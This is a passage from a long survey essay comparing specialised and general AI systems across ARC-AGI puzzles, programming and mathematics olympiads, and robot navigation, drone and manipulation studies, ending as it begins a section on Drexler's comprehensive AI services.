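The model is the same in every row and both columns, but the columns differ in how much of its earlier work it can still use. Extra reasoning effort adds at most about three points with the Provider Adapter, while results with the Standard harness vary by 45 points. Even maximum effort doesn't make up for losing the record of earlier work. Most of what Astra learns about a game therefore seems to be in its context, as AdA's knowledge of a new world was in its memory.

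OpenAI had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

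A harness can also contain adaptation that people did beforehand. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had worked out a strategy for some games, and it didn't transfer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepts general settings that weren't developed for it and that every customer can use.

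By that standard, Astra's 99.9% counts as its own adaptation. I think it is also the fairer figure to compare with people's scores, because people keep their memories between moves without having to choose which ones. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% makes little sense, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, because the 7.8% comes from the Standard harness.

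With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

But it was much more expensive. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private test set. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

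Some of the adaptation may also have happened before the test, during training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with practice on a particular kind of game, but they don't show what Anthropic trained on. OpenAI had the same opportunity with Astra. ARC Prize says that Astra's score isn't proof of artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

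### Tiny networks trained only on puzzles

A small, specialised network can sometimes handle unfamiliar tasks better than a large general system. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 7 million weights and can't hold a conversation or write a program. On the older ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it beat several general models thousands of times larger.

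TRM stores the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes as numbers. It revises the notes six times, then the answer, and repeats this cycle many times with the same two network layers. Training teaches it to improve whatever answer it has so far, so it can correct an early mistake, whereas a language model that writes its answer piece by piece may not be able to.

After training on only 1,000 examples, the two-layer network solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks the larger network overfitted. Larger networks did better in XLand, where training tasks were plentiful.

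The design is also specialised in a narrower sense, since different versions suited different puzzles. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles solved none of the test mazes. Another version, which used attention (a way for the network to relate distant parts of a grid), solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. The general models in the comparison scored zero on both.

General models have since overtaken TRM on the ARC puzzles by a wide margin. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash Preview come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and those for Opus 5 from The Decoder.

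| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 with reasoning | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

TRM was scored on public puzzles and the newer models on private ones, so small differences mean little, but the gap on ARC-AGI-2 is large, at more than 80 points. Grok 4 was already ahead when Jolicoeur-Martineau published her results. Gemini 3 Flash Preview costs only about 20 cents per puzzle, so the general models' lead doesn't depend on spending hundreds of dollars. TRM's scores are still impressive for its size.

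TRM also adapts differently, by learning a separate code for every puzzle, including each of about 1,000 variants made by recolouring, rotating or shifting the grids. It learns these codes by training on the puzzle's examples, which changes its weights. Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four powerful graphics processors. A new puzzle would need further training, while AdA or Astra can start on a new game immediately.

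The general models may have had some specialised practice too. ARC Prize suspects that leading models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

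## Specialised and general systems in programming contests

Developers have entered both specialised and general systems in programming contests for several years, so there are many results to compare on the same problems. The best-documented contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students solve six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks of varying difficulty. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

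People call a contest system specialised for any of these reasons:

- It follows a hand-written strategy, such as rules for choosing which programs to submit.
- Its developers trained the model on a narrow range of data, such as old contest problems.
- It uses extra computation during the test, for example to write thousands of programs for one subtask.

A system can have any combination of these features. Extra computation is the least specialised of them, since a system can use it for almost any task.

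### OpenAI's o1-ioi

OpenAI's language model o1 learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI, describes how the company adapted o1 for the 2024 IOI. It continued the reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems, the language C++ and the contest's submission format. The resulting system, o1-ioi, then competed using this hand-written strategy:

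1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, keeping an input only if at least 75% of its own checking programs accepted it.
3. It ran all the programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. It ranked the clusters using a learned estimate of program quality, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. OpenAI had set the size of the penalties by simulating previous olympiads.
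5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down. After solving a subtask, it used that solution to rule out candidates for broader subtasks.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The system had therefore written many good programs that it failed to pick out.

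OpenAI also measured the effect of each change on simulated contests from the website Codeforces.

| System | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, one program per problem chosen without a strategy | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

Extra training on code added 134 points and the full strategy added another 407. Most of the strategy's gain came from its simplest rule, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. That rule helps only if there are other programs to choose from, so some of the gain is due to the extra computation.

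### o3 on the same problems

OpenAI later tested a newer model, o3, on the 2024 IOI problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. This time OpenAI didn't divide the problems into subtasks or cluster the programs. The submissions scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold.

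During training, o3 learned its own way to check its programs. It often wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs on small inputs. OpenAI concludes that such learned methods made the hand-written strategy unnecessary.

The comparison has several confounds. o3 was a newer model with more reinforcement learning, and the version in this test had more recent training data than the one in the Codeforces test. The test was also retrospective, so OpenAI already knew the problems and how o1-ioi had done on them. OpenAI says that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search of that data found none of the problems. Nobody reported results for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, or for o1-ioi with o3's simpler one, so the effects of the model and the strategy are hard to separate.

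Even perfect selection from the 10,000 programs per problem that scored 362.14 could not have matched o3's 395.64, so it is still fairly safe to conclude that o3 wrote better programs.

### The same model with different strategies

Keeping the model fixed gives a cleaner test of hand-written strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, using gpt-oss-120b, a general language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. Without training it further, they had it write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI and compared ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem.

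| Selection method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the other programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament between clusters | 446.75 |

In the tournament, the model repeatedly compared programs from two clusters and picked the better one. With no change to the model, this method scored almost 147 points more than random selection and passed the gold threshold of 438.3.

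A rule for choosing programs that works for one model may not work for another. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning is close to what OpenAI did with o3, but with gpt-oss-120b it performed worse than choosing at random.

Generating more programs helps only if the system can select the better ones. With the tournament strategy, increasing the number of programs per subtask from 50 to 5,000 raised the score from 332.27 to 446.75. Choosing at random from the larger pool would bring no benefit, because 50 of those programs would be no better on average than 50 newly generated ones.

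### NVIDIA's specialised models

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) combined narrow training, a contest strategy and a lot of computation. The NVIDIA team collected 22,000 problems from past contests and programming websites. A general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote solutions with full reasoning, and the team used these solutions to fine-tune two of NVIDIA's models, Nano and Ultra. Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time, and Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

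For the contest, the team designed a strategy called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from one another. Before each new round, it receives the subtask scores and some of the earlier programs.

The following scores are for the 2025 IOI, whose problems the team excluded from training.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- |
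| Original model, one attempt | 130 (21.7%) | 273 (45.5%) |
| After fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 (46.7%) | 304 (50.7%) |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 (48.5%) | Not tried |
| With GenCorrect and 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano's score but added only about five percentage points to Ultra's. Ficek and colleagues attribute the difference to Ultra's greater initial ability. Ultra also had much less fine-tuning (one pass through about 478,000 examples, compared with Nano's three passes through 1.2 million), so the gains aren't directly comparable.

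Narrow training helped the small model more than a great deal of extra computation did. The original Nano scored 272 with 200 attempts, keeping the best result on every subtask, while the trained Nano scored 291 with one attempt. The trained Nano also beat the original Ultra's single attempt, although it uses about an eighteenth as many weights at a time. A specialised model can therefore be a good choice for someone with limited computing power.

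The general model GLM 5.2 scored 66.0% with a single attempt, more than either specialist. The specialists' teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also scored higher than both, at 55.3%. Fine-tuning Ultra on GLM 5.2's solutions instead raised its score to 59.4%, still below GLM 5.2's score. Much of the specialists' skill evidently came from general models, since reinforcement learning on contest problems without their solutions raised Nano only from 21.7% to 24.9%.

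Another NVIDIA model of the same size allows a rough comparison of narrow and broad training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, started from the same pretrained model as Nano but trained it on mathematics, science, conversation, software engineering and other subjects as well as contest problems. Their model reached gold level at the 2025 IOI, with 439.28 points, and at that year's mathematics olympiad. Ficek and colleagues measured single-attempt scores on the IOI problems of 37.2% for this model and 48.5% for the specialised Nano. Specialisation seems to help here, though Nano also had the advantage of a newer teacher.

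Yang and colleagues used specialisation as a step towards a general model. They trained the model on one domain or group of domains at a time and kept the best intermediate version for each domain as a teacher. Learning from these teachers helped the final model recover skills lost to negative transfer.

### The live run at IOI 2026

For the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues chose the version of Ultra that had learned from GLM 5.2 and adapted it further. They stored its weights less precisely to make it run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted the lower score because they valued many quick attempts over fewer, better ones. In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and used model-written tests to choose ten of them.

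NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. NVIDIA's run took place during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it. The system used up to 760 graphics processors, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people wasn't an equal-resource one.

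The last adaptations may have made little difference. After the contest, the team ran its standard strategy five times on the same problems and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The live score was about 14 points above that average but within the range, so the difference could be due to chance. The team published GenCorrect results only for its fine-tuned models, so it's unclear how GLM 5.2 would have done with the same strategy and processors.

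### How general models did

OpenAI's system would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). OpenAI hadn't trained a model for the contest this time. It used several general reasoning models, with another model and a simple rule to choose the submissions. The score was far better than o1-ioi's a year earlier, but OpenAI didn't disclose how much computation the system used.

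OpenAI's general models also solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system chose its submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, and the runner-up had about half as many points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for using more computation. OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where programmers find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem, according to Understanding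 AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

The evaluation company Vals AI tests models on the IOI problems from 2024 to 2026 in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models can write and run their own tests, but they submit only one program per problem and get no score before submitting it. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), dated 29 October, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have full marks for all three years. They averaged 24 and 32 minutes per problem and cost $5.31 and $6.50, respectively.

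| System | Score on IOI 2026 | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human contestant | 498.27 | Official result, up to 50 submissions per problem |
| NVIDIA's competition system | 535.4 | Unofficial live run, up to 50 submissions per problem |
| NVIDIA's standard strategy | 521.72 on average | Later runs, up to 50 submissions per problem |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 600 | Later test, one final program per problem |
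| GPT-6 Astra | 600 | Later test, one final program per problem |

These two general models beat NVIDIA's specialised system without its contest strategy or its 50 submissions. As with the ARC puzzles, they may have benefited from practice on similar problems, though Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out after the models had finished training.

Strategies can still help weaker general models. Kimi K3 averaged 48.9% over the three years in Vals AI's test, but *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that the same model scored 600 out of 600 on the 2026 problems in a workflow with separate stages for solving, reviewing and verifying. The difference doesn't measure the workflow's effect precisely, because the perfect score is the developers' own result and the Vals AI figure also covers other years. The workflow also reached gold level in the mathematics, physics and chemistry olympiads,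 so it isn't specific to programming.

### From formal proof systems to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised mathematics systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) explains that the problems had to be translated into formal proof languages and that some solutions took days.

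A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points working entirely in natural language, the company announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). An experimental OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems, without tools and within the normal exam time. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted by Willison).

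OpenAI's gold medal in mathematics surprised people who had expected one to require training specifically for olympiad proofs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the mathematician Terence Tao and prediction-market forecasters both seem to have assumed this. OpenAI then used the same model, unmodified, at the 2025 IOI, which is better evidence of generality than the mathematics result alone.

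The 2024 and 2025 results don't isolate the effect of generality, because both the problems and the underlying models changed. The newer systems may be better mainly because language models had improved over the year. Their developers have also published few details about the training, so it is hard to say how much of it was mathematical.

Specialised mathematics systems have improved too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron trained for olympiad mathematics. At the 2026 IMO, the model officially scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The search for proofs took 1,464 GPU-hours.

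General models have done better on the same six problems, though without official grading. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five general models, and Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in its developer's coding agent and in a harness called AutoFyn. The grading gave no partial credit for incomplete proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the grades.

AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 had no room to improve. GLM 5.2's 32.0 isn't clearly better than the 30 scored by the specialised Nemotron, because different graders marked them. Nemotron's own automatic graders had given it about 32 points, compared with the official 30.

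### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and a method that can use more computation overtakes the system. Sutton attributes this mainly to computation getting steadily cheaper. He recommends two general methods, search and learning.

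In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton sees the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers wanted their own insights to win.

A specialised agent can use a general method. Deep Blue was a chess specialist, but Sutton counts the massive search it used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as a general method. Sutton's lesson is therefore compatible with building specialised agents, as long as they rely on search and learning.

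By this standard, only the hand-written strategies in contest systems are clearly the kind of specialisation Sutton warns about. Writing 10,000 programs is a form of search, and fine-tuning on contest problems is a form of learning. Both can use more computation as it becomes available, even if the resulting system is useful only in contests.

OpenAI's systems have come to rely less on strategies designed for contests. o1-ioi needed an elaborate strategy to score 213, while o3 learned to do some of the checking itself and scored much higher with a simple rule. In Vals AI's test, GPT-6 Astra got full marks without any contest-specific selection. Even NVIDIA's strategies now leave more to the model. Earlier systems split each problem into subtasks, but GenCorrect lets the model decide which subtasks to work on, and Ficek and colleagues say it needs far fewer programs as a result.

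Samadi and colleagues' tournament raised a mediocre score to a gold-medal one, which shows the value of human design. But this isn't really evidence against Sutton, who expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term. Stronger evidence would be a hand-written strategy that stayed ahead as models and computing power improved.

Such strategies may not always become less useful as models improve. AutoFyn helped the weaker models more, but GenCorrect helped the stronger one more. Between the first and fifth rounds on the 2025 IOI problems, it added 158 points to Ultra's score and 108 to Nano's, perhaps because Ultra made better use of the feedback. The IOI is no longer a useful test of this for the best models, because they already get full marks.

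## One robot policy for many tasks or one for each

The contest systems in the last section differed in model, training and computation, so the effect of specialising was hard to isolate. Robotics researchers can make a cleaner comparison by training the same network on many tasks together and on each task separately, then testing every version on every task. In several such studies from 2025 and 2026, the shared policy came close to each specialist on the specialist's own task and did much better on the others. The specialists' lead on their own tasks was larger when the tasks were long or had little in common, or when the specialists were given more resources.

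### How sharing helps and hurts

Suppose a robot learns by trial and error how hard to grip a mug. Each trial gives it an estimate of the best force, with a random error of about 1 newton, and it averages the estimates. After 25 trials, its expected squared error is 1/25, or 0.04.

A second robot has 25 trials with mugs and 25 with each of three other objects, and it uses one force for all four. With 100 trials, random error adds only 0.01 to its squared error on mugs. But if the best force for mugs differs by *d* newtons from the average of the best forces for the four objects, that difference adds *d*².

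| Trials per object | Specialist's squared error | Shared policy's squared error | Sharing helps if *d* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.01 + *d*² | 0.17 newtons |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 + *d*² | 0.09 newtons |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 + *d*² | 0.04 newtons |

Sharing therefore helps most when data are scarce and the tasks are similar. The benefit also depends on how the experimenter matches the two robots' data. If the second robot has only 25 trials in total, about six per object, its random error is as large as the specialist's, so it can do no better than the specialist.

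When *d* is too large, the result is negative transfer. In a neural network, conflicting updates can cause this. Training on mugs pushes the weights towards a firmer grip, training on eggs pushes them towards a lighter one, and the network may settle on a compromise that suits neither. If its input shows which object the robot is holding, the policy can learn a separate grip for each, but this uses some of the network's capacity, so a network that is too small for all its tasks has to treat some of them alike.

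### A navigation policy for four kinds of map

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. They generated four kinds of map: open spaces with scattered obstacles ("sparse"), mazes, irregular networks of passages ("graph"), and a mixed kind that included warehouses, labyrinths and caverns. They trained four specialist policies on one kind each and a fifth policy on all four in equal shares. The table shows the percentage of new maps on which each policy reached the goal, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 test maps of each kind.

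| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Mixed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Mixed | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

On each kind of map, the shared policy scores at most half a point below the specialist trained on it. All five policies had the same network and 100 million training steps, so the shared policy got only about a quarter as much practice on each kind of map as the specialist did. Its 1.6-point lead in mazes probably means little, since the policies' average scores typically varied by one to three points between training runs. The shared policy may have done as well as it did because a quarter of the specialists' practice was enough.

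On kinds of map they weren't trained on, the specialists failed in different ways. The sparse specialist drove straight at the goal and crashed in 96.7% of mazes. The maze specialist had been trained in corridors, so in open spaces it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. If the other three kinds of map are equally common, the sparse specialist beats the shared policy on average only when more than 99% of maps are sparse. The specialist for mixed maps did much better on other kinds of map than the other specialists did, presumably because its training was already varied.

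Neither kind of training solved the mazes. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues took a policy trained on all four kinds of map and gave it the directions to the next five points on a route from a standard path-planning program. Its success rate in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. A memory of earlier observations helped less, raising the rate to 81.0%. Planning made far more difference in mazes than the choice between a specialist and a shared policy.

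### Racing drones on unfamiliar tracks

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one policy to race a drone through gates on many different tracks. It practised on 96 generated tracks at a time, and the training program tended to replace a track once the policy had stopped improving on it. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate agent on each of four tracks designed by people. These are the simulated lap times in seconds:

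| Track | Generalist | Single-track agent | Extra time for the generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | 9% |

Green and colleagues describe the generalist as 14.52% slower than the specialists, which is the average difference in lap time as a share of the generalist's times. As a share of the specialists' times, the difference is about 18%.

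All the agents received the same kind of observations and trained for 500 million steps. The single-track agents stopped improving after about 25 million, so they weren't limited by computation. But each was tested on the track it had trained on, while the generalist hadn't trained on any of the four. The 18% therefore includes the effect of unfamiliarity as well as any effect of sharing one network between tracks.

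On 40 unfamiliar tracks, the generalist had a success rate of 69.8% and the single-track agents had a rate of zero, where success means completing at least one lap without crashing. The test somewhat favoured the generalist, because 31 of the tracks came from the same generator as its training tracks. The generalist also flew a real drone around all four human-designed tracks without a failure.

The single-track agents seem to have memorised a flight path. When the researchers added a gate to Figure8, directly on the path the agent already flew, the agent passed through it and then crashed. An agent trained on BigS turned the wrong way at the first gate of Kidney because the first turn on BigS goes in that direction.

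Further training on a single track removed the generalist's disadvantage. The generalist then matched or beat the single-track agent's lap times with less than a quarter as many training iterations. That figure excludes the generalist's original 500 million steps, so the approach is only worthwhile for someone who needs to prepare for many tracks.

Green and colleagues also trained one agent on the four human-designed tracks in turn. Whenever it moved to a new track, its success on the earlier ones fell to zero and never recovered. This is called catastrophic forgetting, an extreme case of negative transfer in which new updates overwrite what the network had learned. Training on many tracks at once reduces the problem because every update reflects all of them.

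### Improving a general policy on many tasks at once

A slightly different question is whether a generalist that is already trained should practise its weak tasks together or one at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated homes, it picked up the requested object about 30% of the time.

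Each task consisted of one object in one scene, and the researchers trained on sets of between 1 and 144 tasks. The robot usually had ten rounds of practice, with 20 attempts at every task per round. They compared three ways of learning from these attempts:

- The policy imitates its own successful attempts.
- The policy stays fixed, and a second network, called a critic, learns to choose the best of 32 movements that the policy proposes.
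- The critic's scores are used as a training signal for the policy itself.

With the same amount of practice per task, single-task experts did slightly better on their own tasks than policies trained on many tasks. But joint training needed less computation. With the fixed policy and a critic, 16 separate runs took 2.9 times as many training steps as one run on all 16 tasks, for similar gains. The choice of method mattered more than whether tasks were trained jointly or separately. On sets of several tasks, the critic methods beat imitation by 15 to 50 percentage points.

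Joint training had a clearer advantage on tasks outside the training set. Practising a single task made the policy worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, while practising many tasks with a critic raised success by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects.

The kind of variety also mattered. Practising with one object in more scenes hardly helped with new objects, while practising with more objects eventually helped with both new objects and new scenes. Skills carried over best between similar shapes. For example, with a critic, training on a spatula helped more with a knife than training on a box did.

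Negative transfer can depend on what the training changes. Both methods that updated the policy made it worse at picking up wine bottles. With a fixed policy and a critic, success rose to about 44% after training on 144 tasks, some involving other bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

Korniak and colleagues repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a collection of manipulation tasks that have less in common, and the single-task experts' lead was larger. After joint training on 64 tasks, the critic barely improved on the original policy, and neither method tested made it better at new tasks. This corresponds to a larger *d* in the grip example.

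### A bank of specialists for household tasks

The largest advantage for specialists comes from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics. The team used BEHAVIOR 2026, a simulated test with 100 household tasks such as cooking hot dogs and installing a modem. Attempts average more than eight minutes of simulated time. One shared model completed 27.20% of 1,000 attempts. When the team chose a model and settings separately for each task, the success rate was 40.60%, and the number of tasks completed at least once rose from 70 to 80.

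The two approaches weren't tested under the same conditions. On the first 50 tasks, the specialised bank used 25 saved versions of the network, while the shared policy used one. The settings could also differ between tasks, including how many movements the robot made before looking again, so some of the improvement may come from better settings rather than specialised networks.

Choosing a model for each task can also inflate the score through luck. If five models each have a 30% chance of success and make ten attempts at a task, the best of the five will score about 47% on average. The team's results come from records selected from larger batches of tests, with ten attempts per task, so this effect could account for part of the 13-point difference. On the benchmark's hidden test set, the team's action model scored 30.95%, though that submission may not have used the same bank of models.

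Even so, specialists could plausibly have a real advantage, because errors compound over a long task as they do in a long plan. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 93.7% to 95.6% raises overall success from 27% to 41%. A specialist's lead could therefore be hardly noticeable when picking up a spatula but large when cooking a meal.

The team also found some signs that specialists benefit from general training. With real robots, the team trained a separate policy for each of 12 tabletop tasks. Average success rose from 54.17% to 57.92% when parts of each network had first trained on all 12 tasks together. The evidence is weak, because this is only nine more successes in 240 attempts and the joint training was in addition to the training on each task. In the household simulation, the specialised bank's success rate rose from 40.60% to 45.40%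 when the team added a general vision-language model to diagnose failures and suggest corrections, and a trained component to carry out those corrections.

In the navigation and object-picking studies, where the models and data were most closely matched, specialists had at most a small lead on their own tasks. The shared policies still did much better on other tasks, as long as those tasks resembled something the policies had been trained on.

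### Training specialists first and combining them

It may be possible to keep the specialists' skills in a single model by training them first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, tried this with an agent that operates computer programs by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Training one agent directly on five programs gave worse results than training a specialist for each, so they used the following procedure:

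1. They trained a separate specialist for each program by reinforcement learning. One AI model set increasingly difficult tasks, and another judged each step.
2. The specialists carried out tasks from their training, and the researchers collected 3,500 successful attempts.
3. A new model learned to imitate these attempts. Training one model on the outputs of others is called distillation.
4. The new model had further reinforcement learning on all five programs.

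The table gives success rates on test tasks in a code editor (VS Code), an image editor (GIMP), presentation software (Impress), a media player (VLC) and a word processor (Writer). The row for distillation alone appears to show the model's results after step 3.

| System | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 13.0% | 23.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
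| Five specialists | 37.7% | 38.5% | 22.0% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Generalist trained directly | 36.2% | 39.7% | 19.9% | 31.4% | 26.1% | 30.6% |
| Distillation alone | 30.4% | 37.2% | 18.4% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 27.9% |
| Distillation and joint training | 40.5% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 34.5% |

Distillation alone produced a model that performed worse than both its teachers and the generalist trained directly. The final round of joint training added 6.6 points and put it ahead of both. Distillation may have helped mainly by providing a better starting point, since an agent that already succeeds in 28% of tasks has more successes to learn from than one that succeeds in 11%. The drone study trained a general policy first and then specialised it, but its second stage also started from a policy that could already do much of the task.

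The networks were about the same size but did not receive equal amounts of training. The final model needed all the specialists' training, then distillation, then another round of reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found that the specialists' gains levelled off after three phases of training, so more of the same training would probably not have helped them much. A fairer test of the procedure would give the direct generalist as much total training as the final model and the specialists received together.

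The differences are also small. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 136 tasks, and each system attempted every task three times. In about 408 attempts, the final model had about nine more successes than the specialists, and the specialists had about six more than the direct generalist. The final model was ahead in all five programs, which is encouraging, but a larger test is needed to show that the order of training made the difference.

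## One general AI system or many specialised ones: Drexler, LeCun and their critics

Some researchers expect the most capable AI to be one general system, and others expect a large collection of specialised ones. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a collection in 2019. In 2026, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and three colleagues argued for specialisation on different grounds. Several critics agree that specialised systems are useful but expect general ones to overtake them.

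### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Earlier writing about very advanced AI often imagined a single mind that pursues its own goals and keeps improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts instead from the services that AI developers actually supply, each of which performs a limited task, such as translating a document or recognising speech. He expects services to multiply and improve until together they can do almost anything people want done, better than humans can. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

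A fixed list of services would fail at the first task that wasn't on it, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a port wants a program that predicts which containers will arrive damaged. In his model, other AI services could do much of the work:

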